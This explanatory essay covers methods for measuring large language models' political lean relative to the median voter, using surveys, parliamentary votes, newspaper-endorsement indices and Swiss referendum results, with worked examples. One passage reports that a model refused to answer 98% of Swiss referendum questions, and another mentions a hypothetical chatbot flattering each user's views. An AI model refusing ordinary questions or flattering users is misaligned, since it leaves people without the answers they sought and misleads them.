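The final score is half the difference between the two biases, (Bias for right − Bias for left) / 2, and runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). If a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, its bias for the left is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, its bias for the right is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Its score is then (−0.3 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.4. A model that agrees with every statement scores 0, so a general tendency to agree isn't counted as political bias.

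Faulborn and colleagues tested 11 models with 30 prompt versions per statement and ran the Political Compass Test for comparison. Across 88,110 responses, no model was clearly right-wing. GPT-4 scored near zero and GPT-3.5 leaned left, though less than on the Political Compass Test. The wording of the statements can affect the scores. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse work shouldn't expect society's support, and also with a World Values Survey statement that the government should do more to provide for everyone.

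A score of zero on this measure means that a model agrees with left-wing and right-wing statements equally, which the median voter may not do. But an evaluator could score the survey's human respondents in the same way. If the median respondent scored −0.1, the model at −0.4 would be 0.3 to the left. The comparison would have to use only the original wording, because respondents never saw the reworded and reversed statements that Faulborn and colleagues created with GPT-4.

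### Why mixed answers can look centrist

As with voters, a score near the middle doesn't prove that a model is centrist. This matters most for base models, which haven't had instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

Faulborn and colleagues found that base models scored close to zero overall but were unstable. One Llama 2 base model leaned moderately left when told to "give your opinion" on a statement and strongly right when told to "please respond". Averaging those results gives a score near the centre, but that doesn't make the model a centrist.

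Aldahoul and colleagues projected three base models and their tuned versions onto the voters' scale, where strong Democrats averaged −3.06 in 2022. Most of the base models scored within about a point of voters who identified with neither party, although Llama scored −1.73 in 2022, between weak and strong Democrats. All three tuned versions scored about −2.75 that year. The researchers also scored each answer as +1 (conservative) or −1 (liberal) and measured inconsistency by the variance of those scores.

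| Model | Move left after tuning, 2022 questions | Move left after tuning, 2024 questions | Variance before tuning | Variance after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The median voter's variance was 0.79, and the variance for strong partisans averaged 0.61. The base models were therefore about as inconsistent as the median voter or more so, and tuning made them about as consistent as strong partisans. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning moved the models left and made their positions more coherent.

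Lower variance is weaker evidence of greater coherence than it appears to be. If answers are scored +1 and −1 and a share p of them is conservative, their variance is 4p(1 − p), regardless of which questions got the conservative answers. A model that gives 20% conservative answers has a variance of 0.64 whether those answers are all about policing or scattered at random. Moving from an even mix to mostly liberal answers must lower the variance, so the move to the left and the gain in consistency are largely the same finding.

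For the same reason, variance can't distinguish random answers from strong views that cancel out, but repeating the questions in a different form can help separate the two. The three base models gave the same answer on more than 85% of the items when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so their answers weren't simply random. It is less clear whether the answers would also stay the same if the questions were reworded, given what Faulborn and colleagues found with older models.

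Both studies found that tuned models were further left than base models, which is good evidence that these chatbots' lean comes largely from tuning. It is weaker evidence that the base models were politically neutral. Base models aren't trained to answer questions, so the questionnaire might have missed a lean that tuning then brought out.

Answers that don't reflect political views can also land away from the centre. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model Aldahoul and colleagues tested, was among the most liberal on the scale they built from bills, even though its votes matched no better than chance when they shuffled the answer options for bills from one Congress. As with voters who answer at random, the position depends on the list of questions. An evaluator can check for this by scoring a few thousand simulated respondents who toss a coin for every answer. A chatbot that lands among them needs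 further tests before anyone describes its politics.

### From parliamentary votes to expert ratings

Outside the United States, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) placed models on a scale built from political parties. It used 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. The models were given only the action each motion proposed, without the arguments for it, and voted for or against. They could also abstain on the Spanish motions.

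The scale comes from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties from 0 to 10. One rating covers economic left and right. The other, called GAL–TAN, runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Chen and colleagues linked votes to these ratings using partial least squares. This method is related to principal components analysis, but it finds the combinations of votes that vary most closely with the expert ratings rather than the combination that varies most between parties.

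They fitted the link on the parties alone and then applied it to the models, so the models' positions are projections. To check the link, they left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from its votes. The predictions recovered between 81% and 97% of the variation in the ratings. This shows that the link works for parties, but not that a model's vote means the same as a party's. Parties also vote for reasons other than ideology, such as loyalty to a coalition.

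The models, mostly small and all now old, came out near the centre or slightly left of it on economics. In Norway they were close to the left-wing parties. In Spain they were between the moderate left and the centre, near the Socialists (PSOE) and two Catalan parties, and far from the conservative PP and the far-right Vox. In all three countries, the models voted most often with left-wing parties and least often with right-wing ones.

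The Dutch results are harder to interpret. The models' votes agreed most with left-wing and progressive parties, several of which score 1 or 2 on GAL–TAN, but the models scored 5 or 6. Mixed answers may explain the difference. Suppose a progressive party at 1.5 and a conservative party at 9 disagree on 100 motions that all count equally. A model that sides with the progressives on 60 of them and with the conservatives on 40 scores 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.5. It agrees more with the progressives but is near the middle of the scale. Chen and colleagues treat the map and the agreement rates as confirming each other, but the two match better on economics than on Dutch cultural issues.

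Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of naming a party as the source of a motion. Most models were less likely to support the same motion when the prompt attributed it to a right-wing party such as Vox or the Dutch PVV. An item that names a party therefore partly measures the reaction to the name, so it is safer to omit party names when questioning both models and voters.

### One respondent against a group average

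A newspaper might report that a chatbot is "further left than strong Democrats". This usually means it is further left than the average strong Democrat, which is a much weaker claim.

Suppose a survey has four questions on healthcare. Among strong Democrats, 60% give four liberal answers, 30% give three and 10% give two, for an average of 3.5. Strong Republicans average 1.1. On a scale where the average strong Democrat is at 0 and the average strong Republican is at 1, a chatbot that gives four liberal answers is at (3.5 − 4) / (3.5 − 1.1), or −0.21. This puts it to the left of the average strong Democrat, even though 60% of strong Democrats gave the same answers.

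Something similar probably happened in Aldahoul and colleagues' healthcare results, which also come from four questions and use the same kind of scale. Of 39 models, 32 have exactly the same score, also −0.21, most likely because they all gave the liberal answer to all four questions. Two models scored even lower, which shouldn't be possible if −0.21 is the score for four liberal answers. But both often failed to take a side in the researchers' prompt tests, so unanswered questions may have distorted their scores.

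The effect explains less of the result for the whole questionnaire. A model that gave 46 liberal answers would have a variance of 0, but the models averaged 0.60, much like strong partisans, so most of them gave a fair number of conservative answers. Still, many strong Democrats must be to the left of their group's average, so a model further left than that average may still be within the ordinary range for strong Democrats.

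Comparisons with the median voter largely avoid this problem, because the median is the middle voter's score rather than an average of all voters' scores. On healthcare the median voter is at 0.39, so the 32 models are to the left of that point no matter how many strong Democrats agree with them.

To show how extreme a chatbot is, an evaluator should give its percentile among individual voters. If 25% of voters give liberal answers to all four healthcare questions, a chatbot that does the same is level with those voters and to the left of the other 75%. So few questions produce many ties, which are better reported separately than combined into a single number. Percentiles also stay the same if someone stretches the scale.

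Random error in voters' scores spreads the scores out, so percentiles make a chatbot away from the centre look less unusual than it is. Using more questions reduces this error.

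## Calculating the score: a worked example

Once the median voter and the chatbot have positions on the same scale for each issue, the evaluator subtracts one from the other and averages the differences. Different averaging methods can rank the same two chatbots in opposite orders.

### Three ways to average the gaps

Let m be the chatbot's position on an issue, v the median voter's position, and d = m − v the gap between them. A negative gap means that the chatbot is to the left of the median voter. With k issues, the three usual scores are:

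Mean signed distance: D = (d₁ + … + d_k) / k

Mean absolute distance: A = (|d₁| + … + |d_k|) / k

Mean squared distance: S = (d₁² + … + d_k²) / k

Suppose a chatbot is 0.3 to the left of the median voter on taxes and 0.3 to the right on policing. Then D is 0, A is 0.3 and S is 0.09. D shows whether the chatbot leans one way overall, while A shows how far from the median it typically is. S is similar to A but gives large gaps more weight, so one gap of 0.6 adds as much as four gaps of 0.3.

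The squared distance has a useful property, which is that it splits into two parts:

S = D² + Var(d)

This follows from writing each gap d as D + (d − D). Its square is D² + 2D(d − D) + (d − D)². The middle term averages to zero across the issues because deviations from a mean add up to zero. That leaves the squared bias, D², and the variance of the gaps. For the chatbot above, the whole 0.09 is variance. A chatbot that is 0.3 to the left on both issues has the same S, but all of it is squared bias.

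### Two chatbots on eight issues

Aldahoul and colleagues report the positions of 39 models on each group of questions from the 2022 CES. On their scale, 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. The table shows two of the models, with each gap measured from the issue-by-issue median.

| Issue | Median voter | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gap | GPT-5.4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
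| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.60 | −0.21 | −0.60 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | 1.05 | +0.72 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.50 | +0.06 | 0.00 | −0.44 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | 0.70 | +0.44 | 0.60 | +0.34 |
| Climate | 0.14 | 0.37 | +0.23 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Police | 0.43 | 0.44 | +0.01 | 0.44 | +0.01 |
| Spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.49 | −0.24 | −0.49 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.32 |

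Claude's gaps add up to +0.31, and dividing by 8 gives a signed distance of +0.04. With the minus signs removed, they add up to 2.61, which gives an absolute distance of 0.33. For GPT-5.4, the corresponding totals are −1.66 and 2.36, which are also divided by 8.

| Score | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed distance | +0.04 | −0.21 |
| Mean absolute distance | 0.33 | 0.30 |
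| Mean squared distance | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| of which squared bias | 0.002 | 0.043 |
| of which variance of the gaps | 0.170 | 0.087 |

Claude is closer than GPT-5.4 to the median voter on the signed distance but further away on the other two measures. The models have the same positions on healthcare, spending and police, so the difference comes from the other five issues. Claude is far enough to the right of the median on guns and abortion to cancel its left-wing positions on healthcare and spending. GPT-5.4 matches the median on guns and is to the left of it on immigration, climate and executive orders. As a result, bias makes up a third of GPT-5.4's squared distance but only about 1% of Claude's.

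The signed distance shows whether a chatbot favours one side, which is the usual question about political bias. But somebody who asks Claude only about gun control gets a position slightly to the right of the average strong Republican, and Claude's left-wing views on healthcare do not offset this for them. An evaluator should therefore publish the absolute distance alongside the signed one.

### How the same answers end up on the left

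The mean signed distance is the chatbot's average position minus the reference point's average position. Claude averages 0.34 and the median voter 0.30, so Claude's distance is 0.04, which places it to the right of the median voter. Any reference point that averages more than 0.34 would place Claude on the left.

The midpoint between the parties, 0.50, is one such reference point. Claude's signed distance from it is −0.16 and GPT-5.4's is −0.41. The median voter is also 0.20 to the left of the midpoint, so an evaluator who treats the midpoint as neutral must conclude that the median voter leans left. Using the midpoint also reverses the ranking by absolute distance, with Claude at 0.35 and GPT-5.4 at 0.43.

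Aldahoul and colleagues combine all 46 questions into one scale, with negative scores on the Democratic side. Claude also falls on the left of this scale, as does every other model. It is among the most conservative models, but it is still to the left of the average woman in the survey and only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

One reason is the position of zero on the combined scale, which principal components analysis normally puts at the average respondent, not the median one. The average strong Democrat scores about −3 and the average strong Republican about +4.2, so zero is 42% of the way from one to the other. On the separate issues, the median voter averages 30% of the way and Claude 34%. If those proportions also held on the combined scale, both would have negative scores, and Claude would still be to the right of the median voter. A negative score alone therefore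 doesn't show that a model is left of the median. But Claude's closeness to the average weak Democrat suggests that it is probably left of the median on the combined scale. If so, the weighting of the questions matters as well.

The number of questions per issue doesn't explain this. Police and spending have eight questions each, guns and abortion six, climate and executive orders five, and healthcare and immigration four. Weighting the gaps by these numbers leaves Claude's score at +0.04, because the extra weight on spending moves it left about as much as that on guns and abortion moves it right.

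Question weights could explain it, because questions that follow the main party divide count for more on the combined scale. If healthcare and spending counted 30% more than the other issues, Claude's lean to the right would disappear, and if they counted double, its score would be −0.08.

Using separate issue scales also gives some answers more weight than others, because each scale sets the distance between strong Democrats and strong Republicans to 1. Suppose strong Republicans give an average of 1.5 more conservative answers than strong Democrats on one issue and 3 more on another. One answer then moves a chatbot by 0.67 on the first issue and 0.33 on the second. If the chatbot gives one more conservative answer than the median voter on the first issue and two more liberal answers on the second, the gaps are +0.67 and −0.67, which average to zero. But counting all the answers together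 puts the chatbot one answer to the left. The median can also shift, because the overall median is generally not the average of the separate medians.

Calculating how much each effect contributes would require the weights of all 46 questions. Without them, the safest description is that Claude is near the median on average when each issue counts equally, and on the Democratic side of the scale when the questions that best separate the parties count most.

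### The voters around the median

All the scores so far measure the distance to a single point, regardless of how spread out the voters are. Political scientists who study representation have measures that include the other voters. In his 1978 paper objecting to correlations, Christopher Achen proposed three alternatives. Proximity is the mean squared distance between a representative and the constituents. Centrism is based on the distance between the representative and the average constituent. Responsiveness is how much representatives' positions change, on average, when their constituents' positions change by one unit.

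To measure proximity for a chatbot at 43, we average its squared distances from the five voters in the first section, who are at 20, 35, 40, 65 and 70. The result is 363. By the same algebra as before, this is the sum of 9, the squared distance between the chatbot and the voters' mean of 46, and 354, the variance among the voters. The variance doesn't depend on the chatbot's position, so the best position on this measure is the mean.

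Matt Golder and Jacek Stramski's 2010 measures of congruence between citizens and governments use absolute distances, so the best position is the median. The table shows these measures for the same chatbot.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute median citizen congruence | The chatbot and the median voter | 3 |
| Absolute citizen congruence | The chatbot and each voter, averaged | 16.6 |
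| Relative citizen congruence | That average and the smallest possible one, which is 16 | About 4% above the minimum |
| Many-to-many congruence | The whole distribution of voters and the whole distribution of positions on the other side | 16.6 if the chatbot is always at 43 |

The top row gives the absolute distance used in a median-voter score. The second and third rows show what that score leaves out. Voters are 16.6 points from the chatbot on average, but moving the chatbot to the median would reduce that average by only 0.6 points.

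Comparing whole distributions is useful because two groups can have the same middle and still be very different. *Measuring representation* (Louwerse and Andeweg, 2020) gives an example from the Netherlands in 1971. On a seven-point scale about abortion, voters for three Christian parties averaged 3.76 and the parties' MPs averaged 3.57. Almost 45% of the voters chose one of the two extremes, but none of the MPs did.

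Many-to-many congruence measures whether a group's views are as varied as the voters', which makes sense for a parliament because it has many members. But a chatbot could get a perfect score by telling each of the five voters exactly what that voter already believed. Evaluators who want to discourage flattery should instead compare the chatbot's answers with a single reference point, such as the median voter.

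Responsiveness has a different advantage, which is that it needs no common zero, but it doesn't measure how close a chatbot is to voters. An evaluator could check whether the chatbot moves right when voters do without working out how far apart they are. Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, explains why this check is not enough. Suppose the minimum wage is 11 dollars and voters go from wanting 10 dollars to wanting 11. A government that responds by raising it one dollar is perfectly responsive, but it has moved the wage from what voters now want to a dollar above it.

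Matsusaka also tested the two measures on 4,192 votes by US state legislators on 33 laws that later went to a referendum. Legislators voted with the majority of their district 66% of the time. When he compared groups of legislators, the more responsive group sometimes agreed with its voters more than the other group did, and sometimes less. Evidence that a chatbot follows changes in public opinion therefore doesn't show how far it is from the median voter.

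### How mixed the answers are

The previous section compared base models with tuned ones by the variance of a respondent's answers, which doesn't involve a reference point. The table gives Aldahoul and colleagues' figures for voters and models, and the share of answers on the less common side that each figure implies.

| Respondents | Variance of answers | Share of answers on the less common side |
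|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.79 | 27% |
| Weak partisans, average | 0.75 | 25% |
| Strong partisans, average | 0.61 | 19% |
| Models, average | 0.60 | 18% |

The last column comes from the earlier formula, 4p(1 − p), and is only approximate for the averages. About 12 or 13 of the median voter's 46 answers favor the side they usually oppose, compared with 8 or 9 for a typical model.

In these figures, the average model is about as inconsistent as strong partisans, which doesn't support the claim in the study's introduction that most models' inconsistency clusters around that of the median voter. On a second measure, how precisely an item response model can locate each respondent, the language models cover roughly the same range as voters. But that precision depends heavily on where a respondent is on the scale, so it is weak evidence about consistency.

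Answer variance is easy to confuse with gap variance. A chatbot that matched the median voter on every issue would have a gap variance of zero, but its answer variance could still be 0.79. Answer variance also depends on the items. When the researchers scored models by which party's majority they sided with, the median variance was 0.66 on bills in Congress and 0.99 on Supreme Court cases. A variance of 0.99 means an almost even split between the parties.

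### Stating the uncertainty

With 60,000 respondents, the median voter's position has very little sampling error. The bigger problem is that some issues have only four questions. The models' most common scores on immigration are 0.00, 0.50 and 0.94, which suggests that one answer moves a model by about half the distance between the parties. Averaging over eight issues reduces that shift to about 0.06, which is still larger than Claude's lean of +0.04. With one more liberal answer on immigration, Claude would score about −0.02.

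An evaluator can report how many changed answers would reverse a verdict. Reversing Claude's direction takes one changed answer, while reversing GPT-5.4's takes about four if each moves an issue by 0.5. One changed answer would also reverse the ranking by absolute distance, because one more liberal answer on immigration would raise GPT-5.4 from 0.30 to about 0.35, past Claude's 0.33.

Another check is to recalculate the score with one issue left out at a time. Claude's score ranges from −0.06 without guns to +0.13 without healthcare. GPT-5.4's ranges from −0.29 to −0.15, so it leans left whichever issue is left out.

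A confidence interval for the signed distance treats the issues as a random sample of all the issues the evaluator could have chosen:

D ± t × s / √k

Here s is the standard deviation of the gaps, calculated with k − 1 in the denominator, and t is 2.36 for eight issues and 95% confidence. The result is +0.04 ± 0.37 for Claude and −0.21 ± 0.26 for GPT-5.4, and both intervals include zero. The difference between the models is more certain, at 0.25 ± 0.23, because they share several gaps. These issues aren't a random sample, so the intervals are only a rough guide to how much a different list could change the scores.

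If the evaluator cares only about these eight issues, the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions within each one. The usual method is to draw questions at random from each issue, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score many times. This works badly when an issue has only four questions. If a model answered all four liberally, every redraw also contains four liberal answers, so the method finds no uncertainty. An exact calculation avoids this problem. If the questions are like random draws from a larger pool, four liberal answers out of four are compatible with a model that answers as little as 40% of the pool liberally. With 46 out of 46, this lower limit rises to 92%.

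Prompt wording adds uncertainty that none of these intervals include. When Aldahoul and colleagues removed the instruction to pretend to be a voter, Claude's new answers agreed with the original ones with a kappa of 0.64. If about half of its answers are "support", this means nearly one in five changed.

The best check is to repeat the calculation on new questions. Aldahoul and colleagues also scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on nine groups of questions from the 2024 CES, which give a signed distance of −0.03 and an absolute distance of 0.23. The sign has changed, as the earlier checks suggested it might. But Claude is again well to the right of the median voter on guns, by 0.91 in a group that also includes policing, and its positions on other issues again cancel this out in the signed distance.

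## Using referendum results instead of surveys

When citizens vote directly on policies, an evaluator can tell which side of an issue the median voter took without a survey or a statistical scale. On a yes/no ballot measure, it is the winning side. Anyone who took the losing side therefore disagrees with the median voter in a known direction.

Suppose the five voters from the first section, at 20, 35, 40, 65 and 70, vote on a proposal at 30 that would replace a law at 60. Each chooses the closer option, so the cut-point between yes and no is halfway, at 45. The voters at 20, 35 and 40 say yes, and the proposal passes. A chatbot that says no must be above 45, to the right of the median voter at 40. A chatbot that says yes could be at 10 or at 43, so its answer doesn't show which side of the median voter it is on. If the vote had been almost tied, the cut-point would have been close to the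 median voter, and either answer would have shown which side the chatbot was on.

The evaluator still has to decide which side of each measure is left-wing. Since a different voter may be in the middle on each measure, the reference point is the issue-by-issue median.

Ballots also record what people did in private, which can differ from what they tell an interviewer. *How Accurate Are Surveyed Preferences for Public Policies?* (Funk, 2013) compared the results of 184 Swiss federal votes with telephone surveys that asked people, two or three weeks later, how they had voted. The share of yes votes differed by 4.7 percentage points on average. In the most extreme case, 72% of respondents said they had supported better conditions for working mothers, but 55% of voters had. The surveys overstated support by about 5 points more for measures that the main left-wing party backed than for those it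 opposed. Weighting the respondents by party and other traits did not remove the gap. A median taken from surveys may therefore be too far left on some issues, which would make a left-leaning chatbot look closer to voters than it is.

### American newspapers and the median voter

In *The Balanced US Press*, Puglisi and Snyder used ballot measures to test whether American newspapers lean left or right of voters. Earlier work had mostly compared newspapers with politicians. Puglisi and Snyder argue in an article on the economics site VoxEU that measuring bias relative to voters calls for comparing newspapers with voters directly.

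"The Balanced US Press" (Puglisi and Snyder) uses 30,525 newspaper endorsements on state ballot propositions between 1996 and 2012, from every newspaper with a circulation above 20,000 and some smaller ones. The paper labels Yes the conservative side of a proposition if at least 60% of conservative interest groups, such as business associations, supported the proposition and at least 60% of liberal ones, such as labour unions, opposed it.

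Newspapers agreed with the majority in about two thirds of their endorsements, and the main index leaves these out. It can be written as:

Right of Median = (C − L) / (C + L)

C is the number of times a newspaper took the conservative side against a majority of voters, and L is the number of times it took the liberal side against a majority. A newspaper that opposed the majority ten times, six on the conservative side and four on the liberal side, scores (6 − 4) / 10, or +0.2. The index runs from −1 to +1.

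The average across all states was 0.01, with a standard error of 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.13 to +0.15, so a large lean in either direction is very unlikely. Puglisi and Snyder also calculated a score from only the propositions on which the winning side got less than 55% of the vote. The median voter is near the cut-point on these propositions, so Puglisi and Snyder could count every endorsement, including those that agreed with the majority. That score was −0.06, which is also not significantly different from zero.

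Newspapers can average zero without each being at the median. In California, 31 newspapers were to the right of the state's median voter, 25 were to the left and one was exactly at zero. Of these 57 newspapers, 31 had scores that differed significantly from zero. Interest groups and parties were much further from the median, and 39 of 41 had scores that differed significantly from zero.

The average also hides large and opposite departures on different issues:

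| Issue | Average position of newspapers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Gay rights and marriage | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Immigration | −0.86 | 0.13 |
| Crime | −0.72 | 0.17 |
| Taxes | −0.60 | 0.11 |
| Gun rights and hunting | +0.14 | 0.47 |
| Abortion | +0.37 | 0.41 |
| Environment and pollution | +0.75 | 0.17 |
| Labour | +0.76 | 0.13 |
| Minimum wage | +1.00 | 0.00 |

Newspapers were to the left of voters on many social issues and to the right on many economic ones, though not on taxes. Voters took the conservative side on 68% of the propositions about gay rights, while newspapers endorsed that side 3% of the time. On the minimum wage, voters took the conservative side on 14% of propositions and newspapers endorsed it 78% of the time. The estimates for guns and abortion are too uncertain to show a direction. The leftward and rightward differences cancel out in the overall average, as Claude's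 did in the previous section.

If endorsements sway voters, a newspaper helps to set the reference point it is measured against. In *The Balanced U.S. Press*, an earlier version of the study, Puglisi and Snyder (2011) calculate how this would affect the index. Suppose voters choose the conservative side half the time, and a conservative newspaper endorses it on 70% of propositions. If the newspaper has no influence, it opposes the majority from the right on 35% of propositions and from the left on 15%, and scores +0.40. Now suppose voters expect its conservative endorsements and aren't swayed by them, but its less common liberal ones cut the conservative side's chance of winning from 50% to 40%. The newspaper then opposes the majority from the left on only 12% of propositions, and its score rises to +0.49. This kind of influence exaggerates a newspaper's lean but doesn't reverse it. When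 the researchers used only propositions decided by wide margins, where endorsements were very unlikely to have changed the outcome, the average was 0.03.

A newspaper's measured bias also depends on which electorate it is compared with. The index uses the median voter of California, but the San Francisco Chronicle was to the right of the median voter in San Francisco County, and the Orange County Register was to the left of the median voter in Orange County. This is a serious limitation for a chatbot with users in every state. The United States has no national referendums, so the method gives medians for individual states but not for the country.

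### Swiss referendums and chatbots

Switzerland holds national votes several times a year, and Barmettler used them to test whether a questionnaire predicts how models vote on actual measures.

The questionnaire came from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates. Barmettler put its 75 questions to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. All 66 models clustered tightly to the left of the average member. Neither a model's country of origin nor whether it was open-source made a detectable difference. This part of the study compares models only with politicians, not with the median voter.

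For the second test, Barmettler gave nine leading models the official information booklets for 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026 and told them to answer yes or no. He used all four national languages and three versions of the text. The main results come from the version with a short summary in German. They cover eight models, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of the time in that version.

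To compare the two tests, Barmettler ordered six parties from left to right and calculated how often each model agreed with each party. He then calculated the correlation, ρ, between a party's position and the model's agreement with it, which is −1 if agreement falls at every step from left to right. On the questionnaire, ρ averaged −0.77 across the eight models, so they generally agreed most with the left. On the referendums, where he used the parties' official voting recommendations, ρ averaged +0.34, and none of the eight values differed significantly from zero. Agreement there peaked near the middle, with five of the eight models agreeing most with Die Mitte, the Centre party. On average, the models agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more often than with the Social Democrats, whereas on the questionnaire they had favoured the Social Democrats by 4 points.

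Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become more cautious when a concrete policy has drawbacks. However, his two tests don't clearly separate principles from concrete policies. One Smartvote question asks about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, which is as concrete as many ballot measures. The Smartvote prompts also included arguments for and against, while the short referendum summaries did not.

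He also suggests that models may reject more proposals when given the details, which would separate them from left-wing parties because those parties more often recommend change. This fits Grok and Mistral. The other six models approved between 45% and 65% of the measures, and voters accepted 46%, so a general tendency to reject proposals doesn't explain their results.

Evidence from other countries is inconclusive. The models that Chen and colleagues tested on real parliamentary motions still voted most often with left-wing parties, which suggests that using real proposals isn't enough to move models to the centre. However, a motion may be only a statement of opinion or a request for government action with no stated cost, and those models were older and mostly smaller.

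The table gives the results for the German summaries and how often each model gave the same answer in all four languages. The last row is a calculation for an imaginary model.

| Model | Agreement with the popular vote | Share of yes answers | Same answer in all four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 50% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85.1% | 45% | 83.3% |
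| Command A | 79.2% | 50% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.9% | 65% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 70.8% | 17% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 54% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.4% | 6% | 83.3% |
| A model that always says no | 54.2% | 0% | 100% |

Some models answered very differently depending on the language of the booklet. Mistral said yes to 17% of the measures in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. It refused 42% of the Romansh questions, but its share of yes answers would still be about 48% if every refusal counted as a no. Llama said yes to 65% in German and 94% in Italian. For these models, a distance from the median Swiss voter measured in German is a poor guide to the answers an Italian-speaking user in Lugano would get.

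### Agreement without a direction

An agreement rate doesn't show whether a model is to the left or right of the voters. Two chatbots that each match the voters on 80% of measures could differ from them in opposite directions. Puglisi and Snyder's index does show the direction, and an evaluator could apply it to the Swiss data after labelling the left-wing side of each measure. Barmettler looks for a direction by comparing models with parties, which shows which party's recommendations a model resembles but not which side of the median voter it is on.

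The index has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how often someone disagrees with the majority. GPT-5.4 disagreed with the Swiss majority on one of 48 measures, so its index would be +1 or −1, the same as for a chatbot that disagreed 20 times, always from the same side. The index therefore means little for a model with only a few disagreements, and an evaluator should report both numbers.

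A model can also reach a high agreement rate by habitually answering no. Swiss voters rejected 26 of the 48 measures, so a model that always answered no would match them 54.2% of the time. Grok, at 60.4%, matched them on only three more measures. Barmettler doesn't compare the models with this baseline, but he does check whether their no answers favour one political side. Grok rejected 91% of the measures where yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where yes was the conservative answer. Mistral rejected 78% and 88%, and neither model's difference was significant. He reasonably concludes that both models avoid change rather than favour one side.

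The content still had some effect on these models' answers, however. Their agreement rates are possible only if voters accepted every measure the models accepted (three for Grok and eight for Mistral).

Answering habits and random answers can also distort the index. Suppose voters take the conservative side on 30 of 40 measures and a chatbot answers by tossing a coin. It will oppose the majority about 15 times from the left and 5 times from the right, for an index of about −0.5. Puglisi and Snyder's separate score for close votes avoids this because it counts all answers, so random answers would average zero.

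### Narrow and wide wins

In the Swiss data, the winning side's share ranged from 50.4% to 84.1%, but neither the agreement rate nor the index accounts for the size of the win. If a left-wing measure wins with 70% of the vote, the cut-point is at the 70th percentile of voters, counting from the left, so a chatbot that opposes it is to the right of at least 70% of voters. If the measure wins with 51%, a chatbot that opposes it may be only just to the right of the median.

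Both studies report close and lopsided votes separately, but neither weights disagreements by the margin of the vote. DeepSeek and Llama have similar overall agreement rates, but they disagreed with voters on different kinds of votes. DeepSeek matched the majority on only 5 of the 13 votes in which the winning side got 55% or less. When the winning side got more than 60%, DeepSeek disagreed with the majority on 3 of the 25 measures it answered, and Llama on 8 of 27. DeepSeek's disagreements with the median voter were therefore mostly on questions that divided the Swiss almost evenly, while Llama more often took a position that a large majority rejected.

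### Known results

Newspapers endorse a side before the vote, but Barmettler tested models afterwards. The models' training data may therefore have included the results, and an answer that repeats a known result isn't evidence of the model's own position.

Barmettler calls this the most serious problem for the agreement rates and checks for it by comparing votes held before and after each model's release. Command A matched 80% of the earlier results and 75% of the later ones, while Llama matched 75% and 62.5%. Neither drop is significant, but each model had only eight later votes, so the test could detect only a very large effect. It also provides little evidence about GPT-5.4, whose 97.9% agreement rate is the one memory could most easily explain.

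Memory of the results could explain why agreement peaked at the centre. Barmettler argues that it can't, because knowing a result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. That is true of any single vote, but a model that repeated all the results would agree with each party exactly as often as that party was on the winning side. If the Centre party wins most often, the model will look centrist. GPT-5.4 matched all but one of the results, so its agreement with any party can differ from that party's record by at most one vote. Its resemblance to the Centre party is therefore not separate evidence about its politics.

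The best remedy is to ask models about a measure before voting day and store their answers. With several federal votes a year, collecting these answers would take time but wouldn't require a new method.

### Who votes, and on what

A referendum reveals the median of only the people who voted. Turnout ranged from 38% to 58% in the federal votes from September 2022 to February 2025 for which Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums, lists results.

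People who don't vote may want different policies from those who do. In *Does Compulsory Voting Increase Support for Leftist Policy?*, Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid (2016) studied the canton of Vaud, which fined non-voters between 1925 and 1948. The fine raised turnout by almost 30 percentage points and support for left-wing positions in referendums by up to 20 points. The researchers argue that a fine is the greatest burden for people with low incomes, who otherwise vote less and tend to want more redistribution.

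An estimate from one canton in the 1930s and 1940s can't be applied directly to today's votes, but a much smaller effect could change a result. In June 2024, 44.5% of voters supported capping health insurance premiums at 10% of income, with turnout at 45.4%. If full turnout had raised support by 6 points, the median voter would have supported the cap, and a chatbot that favoured it would have agreed with the majority instead of opposing it.

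Barmettler doesn't examine turnout. Puglisi and Snyder check whether it matters that some people who go to the polls skip the propositions. In California, the average proposition drew 99.3% as many votes as the race for president or governor, and newspapers' scores were similar whether turnout on a proposition was high or low. They don't account for people who didn't vote at all.

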